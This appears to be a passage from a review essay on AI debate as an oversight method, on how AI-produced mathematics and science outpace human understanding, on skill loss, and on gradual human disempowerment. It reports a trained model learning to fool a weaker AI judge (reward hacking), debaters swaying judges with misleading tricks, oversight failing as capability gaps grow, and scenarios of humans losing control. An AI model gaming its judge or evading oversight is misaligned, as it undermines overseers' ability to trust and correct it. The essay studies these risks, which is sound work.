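People judge somewhat better after a debate, though still not very well. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which 507 people each chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, so guessing would be right half the time. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser that argued for one side did not help, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Weighted votes by small groups of judges did best, at 65.3%, which would still be a poor record for someone deciding whether a grid is safe.

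How the debaters argue also affects the verdict. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about who committed the crime in short detective stories. In some debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or a misleading first impression. These tricks moved verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was right. The study included only debates in which the tricks had swayed at least one AI judge, so the average effect across all such debates may be smaller.

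Companies would probably use AI judges for most debates, because people are slow and expensive. Carro and colleagues found that reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge on code and logic problems. Adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked its claims. In the two pairs where it didn't help, the judges treated the criticism as testimony and checked much less themselves.

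Debate can also help during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on math problems using the verdicts of a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7% and kept accuracy near its peak for much longer. Training with the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge was biased toward length.

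Oversight gets harder as the gap in ability grows. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this gap with Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player rated 400 points above her opponent should score about 91% of the points. When the system was rated 400 points above its overseer, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, but only 13.5% in Mafia (a game of hidden roles), 10.0% in a game about hidden flaws in code, and 9.4% in a war game. The rates fell further for stronger systems.

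### Trust or understanding

Debate can give people *warranted trust*, which is trust based on good grounds, in this case that the judge can check the last claim in the debate and that verdicts reached this way have usually been right. So far researchers have measured how often the verdicts are right mainly on questions whose answers they already knew. Anyone who uses debate on an open question has to assume that it works about as well there.

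The judge who checks the version of a library learns that Alice was wrong about one function, but doesn't understand the program well enough to explain or extend it. Carro and colleagues tested something close to understanding by asking some participants a related question after the debate. These participants answered correctly 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing.

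A debate can still teach people something if its outcome depends on a general point they can grasp. The operator who learns that two lines share towers will look for other lines that do. She would learn much less from a debate that ended with one wrong number in a table.

Debate also relies on what the judge already understands. The operator needs to know what a shared tower means for the grid, and she has to check Bob's claims herself. Debate reduces how much she needs to know, but someone who knew nothing about grids would be easy to mislead.

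### Whether people will approve without overseeing

Machines clearly produce results faster than people can understand them, as OpenAI's 722 mathematics papers showed. But the central argument conflates understanding a machine's results with understanding the grid, which operators must do to write a good specification. An operator who can't follow one line of the controller's proof can still know that storms bring down towers, however many proofs go unread.

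But the controller can make her knowledge out of date. Manoharan points out that a learned controller runs a grid under different conditions from those human operators chose, so safety estimates based on past data can fail. The city's operators had been through many storms while importing 90 MW, but none while importing 180 MW. They would have to relearn how their grid behaved, and might not realize they needed to.

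The number of decisions is also a problem. If the controller proposes 500 changes a day and an operator needs ten minutes to assess each one, she can assess 48 in an eight-hour shift. She will have to approve the other 452 unread or delay them, and approving them will be tempting because most proposals will be fine. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* includes the argument that businesses have an incentive to weaken oversight, and that people examine AI systems less closely as they come to trust them.

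Yu and Jia call this kind of approval "symbolic oversight." People can avoid it by choosing well which proposals to assess. An operator may protect the city better by using her 48 assessments on proposals for stormy nights than on the first 48 of the day. To choose those proposals, she has to know why storms matter, which she learned by running the grid herself.

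## How a community loses the ability to understand

If the AI controller runs the city's grid from now on, future operators may never learn why storms matter. A whole community can lose understanding in the same way, without anyone choosing it. Machines can produce results faster than people absorb them, employers can reward work other than understanding those results, and people can lose the skills needed to catch up. Mathematicians have described this process in unusual detail, because they can now check many results far faster than they can understand them.

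### From open problem to textbook

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, asks what mathematicians want when they say they want to solve problems. His first answer is to solve as many as possible. Wrong proofs would meet that goal, so someone also has to verify each proof. Verified proofs can be unreadable, so someone has to explain them. A clear explanation achieves little until other mathematicians accept the result and use it in their own work. Finally, the community makes the best results standard by finding the right general statement and a better proof, and teaching both to students. Tao notes that generating proofs is the only one of these five stages that was ever an explicit goal.

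If AI speeds up some stages more than others, he expects results to pile up between them:

| Stage | Who does it | What piles up before it |
|---|---|---|
| Generating | Mathematicians and AI systems | Open problems |
| Verifying | Referees and proof assistants | Unchecked proofs |
| Explaining | Authors, increasingly with AI | Checked proofs with no readable write-up |
| Accepting | Editors, volunteer referees and colleagues | Readable papers that no one has reviewed |
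| Making standard | The whole field, over years | Published results that no textbook includes |

Tao describes this as a move from proof scarcity to proof abundance. There were early signs by August 2026, when a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's unsolved problems already had dozens of AI-generated proofs. Tao thought many were probably correct, but often no expert had volunteered to check them, and several of the people who submitted the proofs said they weren't qualified to check them.

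A tool that speeds up one stage mostly moves the backlog to the next. Lean can quickly check a backlog of proofs, but those proofs then wait for someone to explain them. AI systems will probably get better at explaining too, and then the papers will wait for referees. Tao thinks the last two stages are the hardest to speed up, because they consist of people coming to agree about what matters. He also thinks these stages produce much of the value, since many applications become possible only after people have fully digested a theory. AI systems learned mathematics from the textbooks that this slow work produced.

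Tao adds that an explanation can be too smooth. Human authors who struggle with a step tend to leave signs of it, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, and readers learn where to slow down. When he was much younger, Tao covered a page of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes. He learned how Bourgain thought by fighting through such papers.

Digesting even one short proof can take a lot of work. In *Even more on AI and math*, a computer scientist describes how a colleague gave ChatGPT a problem that he had posed in 2015. In under an hour, it produced a proof more than seven pages long. Although this was his own research area, he could not see the intuition behind the proof or keep all the notation in his head. He decided it would be easier to prove the theorem himself, and did so in two pages. Knowing the answer helped, but the work still put him behind on everything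 else.

The number of such proofs is growing quickly. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) examined all 32,944 mathematics preprints from March 1 to August 20, 2026. Of these, 3,575 included a disclosure of AI use, and in 1,712, about 5% of the total, AI had made a substantive mathematical contribution. By late November, according to Quanta Magazine, about half of new mathematics papers included a disclosure of AI contributions. Some of this rise may come from greater openness, since the Leiden Declaration had asked mathematicians in June to disclose their tools.

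### When results double every year

Suppose a field verifies 1,000 results in the first year and twice as many in each year after that, while its members can understand 900 a year.

| Year | Verified that year | Verified so far | Digested so far | Share understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| 2 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 1,800 | 60% |
| 3 | 4,000 | 7,000 | 2,700 | 39% |
| 4 | 8,000 | 15,000 | 3,600 | 24% |
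| 5 | 16,000 | 31,000 | 4,500 | 15% |

These figures are only an illustration, but extra staff would not change the pattern much. If researchers could digest 1,800 results a year from the start, they would understand about 26% of the results after five years and 16% after six. Doubling the rate therefore delays the decline by about one year. To keep the share steady, they would have to double their rate every year, as the number of new results does.

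A falling share isn't in itself a loss of understanding, because the field still digests 900 results a year. If its members choose well, those may be the 900 that matter most, but they have to know something about a result to judge whether it matters. People also build on the undigested results. If an engineer used three results picked at random from the 31,000, there would be about a 0.3% chance that anyone understood all three. In practice she would pick better-known results, so the real chance would be higher.

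In laboratory sciences, the backlog forms earlier, before hypotheses are tested. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that about 44% of them said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years toward later stages such as experiments and data collection. About 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Of those who save time, 46% spend more than a quarter of it checking AI output, which is more than an hour and three-quarters for someone who saves seven hours.

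The researchers recruited these scientists through online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented, and the answers are only the scientists' own estimates. The answers also concern a shortage of verified results more than a lack of understanding. A biologist with a hundred untested ideas about a protein doesn't yet have any results to understand. But if automated laboratories test those ideas, biologists could, like the mathematicians, have more verified results than they can understand.

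### Solved problems as a proxy for understanding

For most of the history of mathematics, a solution to a famous problem was good evidence that someone had understood something new. The easy methods had already failed, so whoever succeeded probably had an idea to teach. Tao lists several other goals that used to advance along with solving problems, such as developing techniques and training students. Mathematicians could use solved problems as a proxy for these goals and seldom had to spell them out.

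Tao quotes Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Suppose a landlord has to keep a room at 20°C and is judged by a thermometer on the wall. The reading is informative as long as the easiest way to raise it is to heat the room. If he finds he can hold a match under the thermometer instead, the reading can stay at 20 while the room is cold. Tao thinks AI is especially likely to cause this problem in mathematics, because AI systems are good at finding where a measure differs from the thing it measures, and AI companies profit from achievements they can easily advertise.

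Mathematicians had built careers around the proxy long before. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, jokes that in his profession definitions are worth nothing, exposition counts against you, and the best jobs go to whoever proved the hardest theorems. He considers the definitions in one of his preprints his most innovative work. Other mathematicians developed them into a 700-page book, but he never submitted the preprint to a journal. He made his reputation by using one of the definitions to solve a well-known conjecture.

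Bessis also describes how claiming a result can stop others from working on it. Just before his last invited talk, he found what he considers his best theorem and added it to his final slide without a written proof. He hoped a young mathematician would work it out properly, but later realized that claiming the theorem had removed the incentive to do so. Machine proofs could have the same effect on a much larger scale, since the present rules give little credit for working out why a theorem is true after a machine has proved it.

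Weinreich (2026) makes the same point about papers in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*. A paper used to certify that its author had done mathematics and completely understood a piece of it. It no longer certifies either, now that an AI system can write it. Tao wants to move some of the prestige from being the first to prove a theorem to digesting theorems. Weinreich doubts that this will work, because checking large numbers of machine-written papers sounds boring, and he expects companies to offer to automate the refereeing too.

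### What the Fields medalists declared

Tao and 24 other mathematicians published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) on September 11, 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. All 25 have won the Fields Medal, one of the highest awards in mathematics. They wrote that AI companies were harming mathematics by treating its open problems as a benchmark. They called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and said that mass-producing true-or-false answers could destroy fertile ground.

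The medalists say that mathematicians used to spend years discussing and simplifying a major proof until students could learn it from a textbook, but that companies now often announce results in a rush, without isolating the new ideas or properly crediting earlier work. They also say that supervisors choose problems to develop students' skills, and that a student loses that exercise if a machine solves the problem first. They accept that AI could speed up genuine understanding, and think the outcome depends largely on the people who control it.

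The papers discussed in this section offer little evidence that the damage has already happened. The best precedent is probably foliation theory, where, by Thurston's account, his own rapid success helped drive other mathematicians out of the field even though many problems remained unsolved.

### The case for welcoming the results

More than 7,200 people signed the declaration within five days, but some prominent mathematicians did not. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, agrees that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by looking at the gaps between cubes. The gaps between 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 are 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those gaps differ by 12, 18 and 24, which go up by 6 each time. He never found a proof, but when he later studied such patterns at school, he understood them much better because he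 had found them himself.

He objects to making understanding the main goal for everyone. Some mathematicians solve problems to gain understanding, but others want understanding because it helps them solve problems, and he doesn't want to tell these problem-solvers that their temperament is wrong. His objection to the declaration is fair, but it offers little comfort to the problem-solvers, who have the most to lose if machines solve the problems first.

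Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind goes further in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He argues that mathematicians routinely use theorems they do not fully understand, so formally verified AI proofs simply give them more tools. Having too many results to study might even force them to decide what is worth understanding. He compares solving hard problems to finding longitude at sea, once a great scientific challenge, which satellite navigation has made trivial without anyone missing the difficulty.

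Nguyen is right that people lose little when a machine takes over a task they did only as a means to an end. But satellite navigation is an imperfect parallel for answers that no one understands, because engineers understand it very well. They can explain how a receiver works out its position from the timing of signals, and they can find the fault when it goes wrong.

In the other response that Proofs and Prompts published, M. Levent Doğan agrees with the medalists about understanding but thinks they criticize their own profession too little. Universities spent decades counting papers and citations, and he finds it strange to blame machines for becoming very good at producing what universities rewarded. This seems right, and it means mathematicians could fix part of the problem without persuading any company to change.

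### Who will do the digesting

If understanding depends on people who work through results, it matters how many of them stay in the field. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions, conducted in September and early October. Of the 266 who answered a question about staying in academic mathematics, 69.9% said their chance of doing so had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all the respondents answered before OpenAI released its 722 papers.

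Some described the incentives directly. One had published a couple of papers that were essentially write-ups of AI-discovered proofs, and said that they were good for a CV but "I am not proud of them." Another feared that a university choosing between spending $2,000 on computing and $40,000 a year on a postdoc would choose the computing.

Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check. It spread through departmental mailing lists and by word of mouth, so worried people may have been more likely to answer, and someone who feels less likely to stay may still stay. But even a modest loss of people would change the earlier example. If the field's capacity to digest results fell by 10% a year, the share it understood after five years would be only slightly lower, at 12% instead of 15%. In the fifth year, however, its members would digest about 590 new results instead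 of 900, a loss of understanding that anyone who looked only at the share could easily miss.

*The Industrialization of Research* describes how a university could reach this point through sensible decisions. If AI can do in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, it makes sense to hire fewer students. Output rises at first, but later too few trained scientists are left to evaluate and correct the AI systems.

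The small projects may matter most. One survey respondent got a first paper by doing simple, tedious calculations for an older student, who then mentored them for the rest of their doctorate. AI could now do those calculations easily.

### What happens to skills

Researchers have begun to test whether people who use AI lose skills or fail to acquire them. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews many of these experiments and separates how well people perform with AI from how well they later perform without it.

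In *How AI impacts skill formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterward, those who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI users did not finish significantly faster either. Based on screen recordings, people who asked the assistant questions and stayed engaged seemed to learn more than those who handed over the work, but participants chose how to use it, so better learners may have been more likely to stay engaged. The experiment covered one short task, so it can't show whether the AI users would have caught up after a month of working with the library.

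*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) followed 55 participants for two days after a programming session. At the end, 65% of those who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 45% of those who had used it. The group without AI had spent nearly twice as long on one task, which may explain part of the difference. Recalling a line also doesn't show that someone understands the program.

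Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a larger trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. As Fan reports, students with a standard GPT-4 tutor did 48% better on practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without the tutor. Another group, whose version gave hints instead of answers, did 127% better in practice and showed no detectable loss on the exam. The tutor's design therefore matters a great deal. The trial can't show how students would do after years of tutoring, or whether they would change their habits after a few bad exams.

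Some results suggest that using an assistant can improve learning. In an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, those who had used an assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it, enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile. Most of this gain remained a week later, mainly among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts.

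Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who, unlike these learners, already had the skill. The doctors worked at four Polish centers that had begun to use AI in colonoscopies to point out adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centers introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

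This result is worrying because doctors need this skill to notice when the AI misses something. But the study was not randomized, so the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed between the two periods. Three months is also too short to show whether the decline would continue, level off or reverse if the doctors practiced without AI.

The longest record comes from competitive programming. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of a practice site from 2018 to 2025. Signs of reliance on AI predicted smaller gains in skill among users who replaced practice with AI, but not among those who used it alongside practice. Nobody assigned users to either group, so less motivated programmers may have been the ones who stopped practicing.

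Fan concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI erodes skills across a whole population. Experiments that measure learning are small and short, and AI companies' huge conversation records don't show what users can do alone. A gradual loss could therefore go on for years before anyone measured it.

For a community, failing to train people is probably worse than letting experts' skills decline. The doctors could presumably regain their skills with practice, but people can't regain a skill they never learned. The computer scientist who found his own two-page proof doubts that he could have done it without years of work on related results. He asks whether he would have put in those years if he could have pressed a button and waited an hour.

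### Illusions of understanding

People are more likely to repair a loss of understanding if they notice it. In 2024 the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett warned in *Nature* that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less, partly because they would overestimate what they understood. Most people think they know how a zipper works until someone asks them to explain it. A scientist with an accurate model of a disease might similarly overestimate how well she understands the disease.

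Messeri and Crockett also warn that scientists may believe they are exploring every possible hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI can help them test. Some scientists in Codreanu and colleagues' survey reported a shift toward safer questions, which would fit this concern but could have other causes.

Good work done with AI can also hide a lack of skill from other people. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with the option of AI help, and then alone again. In the final round, those who had asked for help got 3.42 items right per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Weaker participants may have been more likely to ask, so using AI may not have caused the gap. Either way, the assisted scores of those who asked for help overstated what they could do alone, and would have misled a teacher who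 saw only those scores.

Weinreich compares such a person to a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once and passes each one's moves to the other. The novice is guaranteed either a win and a loss or two draws, without knowing anything about chess. Weinreich fears that mathematicians will end up like this, taking proofs from one AI system and explanations from another. He mentions a blog post in which Tao digested an AI-found counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a century-old problem in algebra. Tao disclosed that the post reported AI-generated thoughts. The comparison seems unfair to Tao, who could presumably defend the explanation in front of other experts. A student who had only ever passed on such explanations might not find out that she couldn't defend them until someone asked her a question.

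## Gradual disempowerment and the loss of understanding

A society that lost much of its understanding could still be well governed if its institutions kept serving its people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that they would. The title refers to humans losing influence over society through many small handovers to AI rather than a single takeover. This could happen without anyone planning it or any AI system rebelling.

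### Why institutions serve people

The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states currently serve human interests fairly well.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. But these systems also serve people because they can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
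4. These systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. A loss of influence in one system speeds up losses in the others.
6. People could end up unable to "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes," with no practical way back.

The argument rests mainly on its second step. A government funded by income tax has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated. It also needs clerks to carry out its orders and soldiers who won't refuse them, which limits how badly it can treat people. If AI companies pay most of the taxes and AI systems process the forms and police the streets, the government loses these reasons to treat people well, even if elections continue as before. Cultural movements have faced a similar limit, since one that taught its followers to stop working would soon run out of food, but such a movement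 could last once machines do the work.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while the share that people control falls from all of it to a fifth. Their disempowerment is relative, because they are still twice as rich as before. If their share then falls to a twentieth, the disempowerment becomes absolute, because they have half of what they started with. People would probably welcome the first change, and by the second they might have too little influence to stop it.

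Losses can also spread from one system to another. A company that replaces its staff with AI has more money for lobbying and may win laws that make replacing staff easier. It may also use AI-written media to persuade voters that this is progress.

Oil states offer a partial test, because their governments get their money from oil and don't need their citizens' taxes. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses them to argue for taxing tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write, before governments lose their reason to care about citizens. It lists Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states where most people live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money has greatly raised living standards. Those two countries are better evidence for relative disempowerment, since their citizens are fairly comfortable but have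 little say in government. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. So a government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes may still answer to them, at least if strong institutions are in place before the money arrives.

### How much people have to be needed

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) turns part of this argument into a bargaining model in which people and AI divide a fixed stock of resources such as land and energy. The model treats AI as if it had its own goals, without assuming anything about its inner life.

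Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands. People then need a tenth of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI. An AI that doesn't care about them will give up resources only in exchange for what people contribute. If a third of its output depends on people, both sides can benefit from a deal, as long as a third of the resources is enough to keep human workers and institutions going. If less than a tenth of its output depends on people, no such deal exists. The AI's capability makes no difference, because greater capability raises the value of human help and the value of doing without it in the same proportion.

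People could also get their tenth by threatening to cause losses. If AI needed nothing from them, they would have to be able to destroy or block more than a tenth of its output. But as output grows, a loss of fixed size becomes a smaller share of it. A loss equal to a tenth of output today will equal a hundredth when output has grown tenfold.

People may not get a good deal even when one is possible, because a much stronger bargainer needs to offer only enough to keep them working. A group has no leverage if another group could do its work just as well, so any remaining leverage may belong to the few who control something scarce, such as chip factories.

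Mohseni compares people to American horses and mules, whose numbers fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. The comparison leaves out an important difference. Unlike horses, people can own shares in the companies whose technology replaces them.

### Owners and institutions

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* criticizes the disempowerment argument by looking at who owns capital. If AI does all the work and earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. AI can invest their money for them, and governments can tax the proceeds. A small number of people would probably become extremely powerful, which is bad but different from everyone losing power.

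The critic also doubts that the leaders would lose power. A few dozen people control the leading governments and AI companies. If AI is aligned, so that it reliably does what they want, they can ask truthful AI advisers whether they are about to lose control. They are also few enough to coordinate. The critic guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

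This reply assumes that the people who formally control an institution also control it in practice. The British government acts in the king's name, but the king decides very little of what it does. But kings noticed they were losing power. Charles I fought a civil war over it and was executed.

*Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, by a *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author, responds to the proposal that everyone should have a personal AI representative. States and corporations would have representatives too, and could pay for better ones. Someone who sues a large company today may face a better legal team, but she can sometimes outsmart it because both sides rely on human brains. She may lose that chance if the company can buy far more computing power. The company's AI systems can also share information and work toward one goal, while millions of personal ones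 represent people who disagree. The author thinks personal representatives would help, but that people also need something like a state that works to empower them. The author admits that nobody knows how much an advantage in computing power would matter in such negotiations, and experiments on this would be useful.

The critic is probably right that power would concentrate in a small group of people before humans lost it entirely. But most people would be outside that group, and for them the two outcomes could look much the same.

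*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that gradual scenarios describe feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would correct them, such as people interpreting what is happening to them and organizing against it. Jedlička expects serious social conflict as AI spreads, possibly before the most advanced systems exist, because people react to what they expect. This is a fair objection to any scenario in which societies drift toward disaster without opposition. However, it doesn't show that the opposition would succeed, and people can only oppose changes they have noticed.

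### Whether people would notice

Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require any loss of understanding. Workers could see that nobody needed them and still be unable to change it. A loss of understanding would make matters worse by weakening the corrections that Jedlička expects. People might be unable to tell whether institutions still served them, to argue against decisions whose reasons they didn't understand, or to manage if they lost the AI systems.

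Suppose an AI system runs a country's health service, and life expectancy rises by two years. Voters are pleased, but they have no way to know whether the same money could have bought four. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario in which governments respond to visible emergencies but neglect a slow loss of human influence. In this scenario, elections still take place, but representatives approve what algorithms recommend.

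Voters have never understood most policy. Few could explain how a central bank sets interest rates, yet democracies have coped. Voters judge governments partly by results. Like patients, they also rely on experts to question one another, and they rely on opposition politicians and journalists to report what the experts say. If only the health service's AI could estimate what the service's budget should achieve, voters would lose that help.

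AI advisers could provide such help far more cheaply. A citizen could ask one to read the whole budget, find the lines that affect her and explain what the government's opponents would say about them. Very few people have ever had an expert on call, and citizens who did would be better informed on many questions than any earlier electorate. An adviser could also spend more time on a local planning dispute than any newspaper does.

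But the adviser has to be independent of the institution it reports on, and people have to want the truth from it. The critic, trying to make the best case that gradual disempowerment is a risk, describes a society where most people choose AI systems that flatter them. These systems are accurate about anything users can check, but they play down distant risks. Their good record would be weak evidence that they are right about the slow changes that matter here.

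*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use chatbots in practice, suggests how the drift could start. People will compete with others who use AI before they compete with AI systems working alone. If teams that use AI do better work, the market will favor them even if that work expresses their own values less faithfully, and each user will still feel in charge.

### Arguing against a decision

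A woman who is denied disability benefits can appeal if she knows the reason, for example by showing that the office used last year's medical report. If the decision came from a model that weighed thousands of factors in a way nobody can follow, she can only say that she thinks it is wrong. Kulveit and colleagues worry that citizens in general could end up in her position, governed by decisions they can't criticize.

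Heidari and Mohseni overstate the point when they write that "what we do not understand we cannot contest or correct." A court can overturn a decision because the official who made it had a conflict of interest, without judging its technical merits. Villagers can refuse to let the government flood their valley without knowing any hydrology. People can also object to results. If the benefits office rejects twice as many applicants in one town as in a similar town nearby, someone should find out why.

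These methods let people block a decision but are less useful for finding a better one. Villagers who want the reservoir built elsewhere need someone who can identify another site that would work. Blocking also becomes harder to defend as the system's record improves. The critic thinks it will be reasonable to regard human decision-making as an inefficiency, and compares it to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. But a ten-year-old whose parents treat her badly can go to a teacher, another adult able to judge the parents. If no person can judge the AI system, people have to take their complaints to another AI system.

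That may work well. An AI advocate could find the outdated medical report in seconds and would cost much less than a lawyer. The woman would win her case without understanding the model, just as clients win cases without understanding the law. A human judge can follow both lawyers, but if the judge is also an AI system, no person has followed the dispute, and people have to trust that the whole arrangement is fair. This is the same problem as overseeing a single AI system, but across a whole legal system.

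### If the machine stops

In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live in separate underground rooms and can no longer survive without the worldwide Machine that supplies their air, food, light and conversation. Each person who maintains it knows only a small part, and nobody understands the whole. When the music starts to sound wrong, people complain to the committee in charge of repairs, and eventually learn that the repair system also needs repair. They get used to the bad music, and then to worse faults. When the Machine finally stops, the people underground die, though some outcasts on the surface survive.

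The story is a surprisingly good fit for the worry about noticing. People see the faults, but they have no idea how the Machine should work, so they can't tell a nuisance from the start of a collapse. The story is a weaker fit for the worry about arguing, because the main dissenter is up against punishment more than a lack of understanding. He has climbed to the surface without permission, and the authorities threaten to expel him there for good.

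Forster makes the collapse total by assuming that there is only one Machine, that it has no backup and can't explain its own faults, and that its people are too weak to live anywhere else. A real society would probably have AI systems from several companies and older versions in storage, and the systems could help repair one another. But a society might also lose a system without a breakdown, because the supplier went bankrupt, a government ordered the supplier to switch the model off, or an enemy attacked the data centers.

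People already depend on electricity so heavily that a great many would die if it disappeared everywhere tomorrow, even though thousands of engineers know how to rebuild a grid. Heidari and Mohseni think human survival ultimately depends on keeping the ability to rebuild or replace the systems people rely on. *The Industrialization of Research* warns of a dependence with "no obvious exit," in which scientists need AI to explain the theories that AI has produced.

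The number of people who keep this ability matters less than whether anyone does. Suppose a country needs about 900 engineers to run its grid without AI, and each engineer can train two more every three years. If it has kept 100 engineers, it will have 900 after six years, and if it has kept only ten, it will have 810 after twelve. If it has kept none, it will have to start from manuals, and the skill-loss studies suggest that an unused skill may fade before anyone thinks to measure it. Even with 100 engineers, the country could not run its whole grid right away, so it would also need equipment that works without AI.

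### Crumbs from the table

Ted Chiang's very short story "Catching Crumbs from the Table" (*Nature*, 2000) is an imagined editorial from a scientific journal, set after enhanced people called metahumans have taken over research. They share their findings directly from mind to mind, and ordinary scientists can't follow them. Nobody disputes that metahuman devices are useful, but human research now consists mostly of interpreting metahuman publications and taking the devices apart to see how they work.

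Chiang assumes that the metahumans mean no harm and that the supply of inventions won't stop, so his story separates the loss of understanding from the dangers in Forster's story. Its human scientists are safe and probably healthier than before, but they no longer contribute anything new. Some readers may find this sad even without a risk of collapse, while others may think that a society with good medicine has lost little when its scientists become interpreters.

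The editorial also suggests that human researchers might find a treatment that raises intelligence step by step until ordinary people can join the metahumans. If they did, a loss of understanding that looks permanent would be temporary. No one has such a treatment today, and the story shows why people might hesitate to use one. In the story, parents can arrange for a child to become a metahuman, but they would then be unable to understand the child.

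### Lives lost by waiting

Slowing down to preserve understanding could lead to deaths. If AI finds a drug that would save 10,000 people a year, and doctors wait three years for an explanation, 30,000 people die in the meantime.

Heidari and Mohseni reply that doctors can use a treatment before anyone can explain it, as they did with anesthesia and lithium. In an extreme emergency, the two would even put speed ahead of understanding in the research itself. They admit that money spent explaining a drug that already works can't be spent on finding another.

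Kulveit and colleagues' argument gives little reason to delay such a drug. A hospital can stop prescribing it, and doctors still decide who gets it. The danger comes from handing over to AI the decisions about what the hospital is for and who runs it. Society could therefore adopt discoveries quickly while being slow to hand over authority, though competition between hospitals may make that hard to sustain.

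### Whether people could take control back

People regularly hand over decisions and later take them back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. Disempowered people might still be numerous and prosperous. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that people might keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI. For example, a town that can always get clean water has kept something important, even if nobody there can operate the pumps.

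Whether a loss is reversible depends on both leverage and understanding:

| | People understand the systems | People don't understand the systems |
|---|---|---|
| **The systems still need people** | People can demand changes and say what they should be | People can stop the systems, but may not know when to or what to do next |
| **The systems no longer need people** | People can see what has gone wrong, but can't force a change | People depend entirely on how the systems treat them |

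Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with the move from the top row to the bottom one. A loss of understanding moves people from left to right. This second move is easier to reverse because people can study again, but they have less reason to if nobody needs their work. They may also have less time than the word "gradual" suggests. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* points out that the process might take only a few years. The country with 100 engineers took six years.

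The critic argues instead that a slow problem gives people time to study it as it develops, and that they will have powerful AI to help them, so waiting may be better than guessing at solutions now. This seems right for problems that people can see and still have the power to fix.

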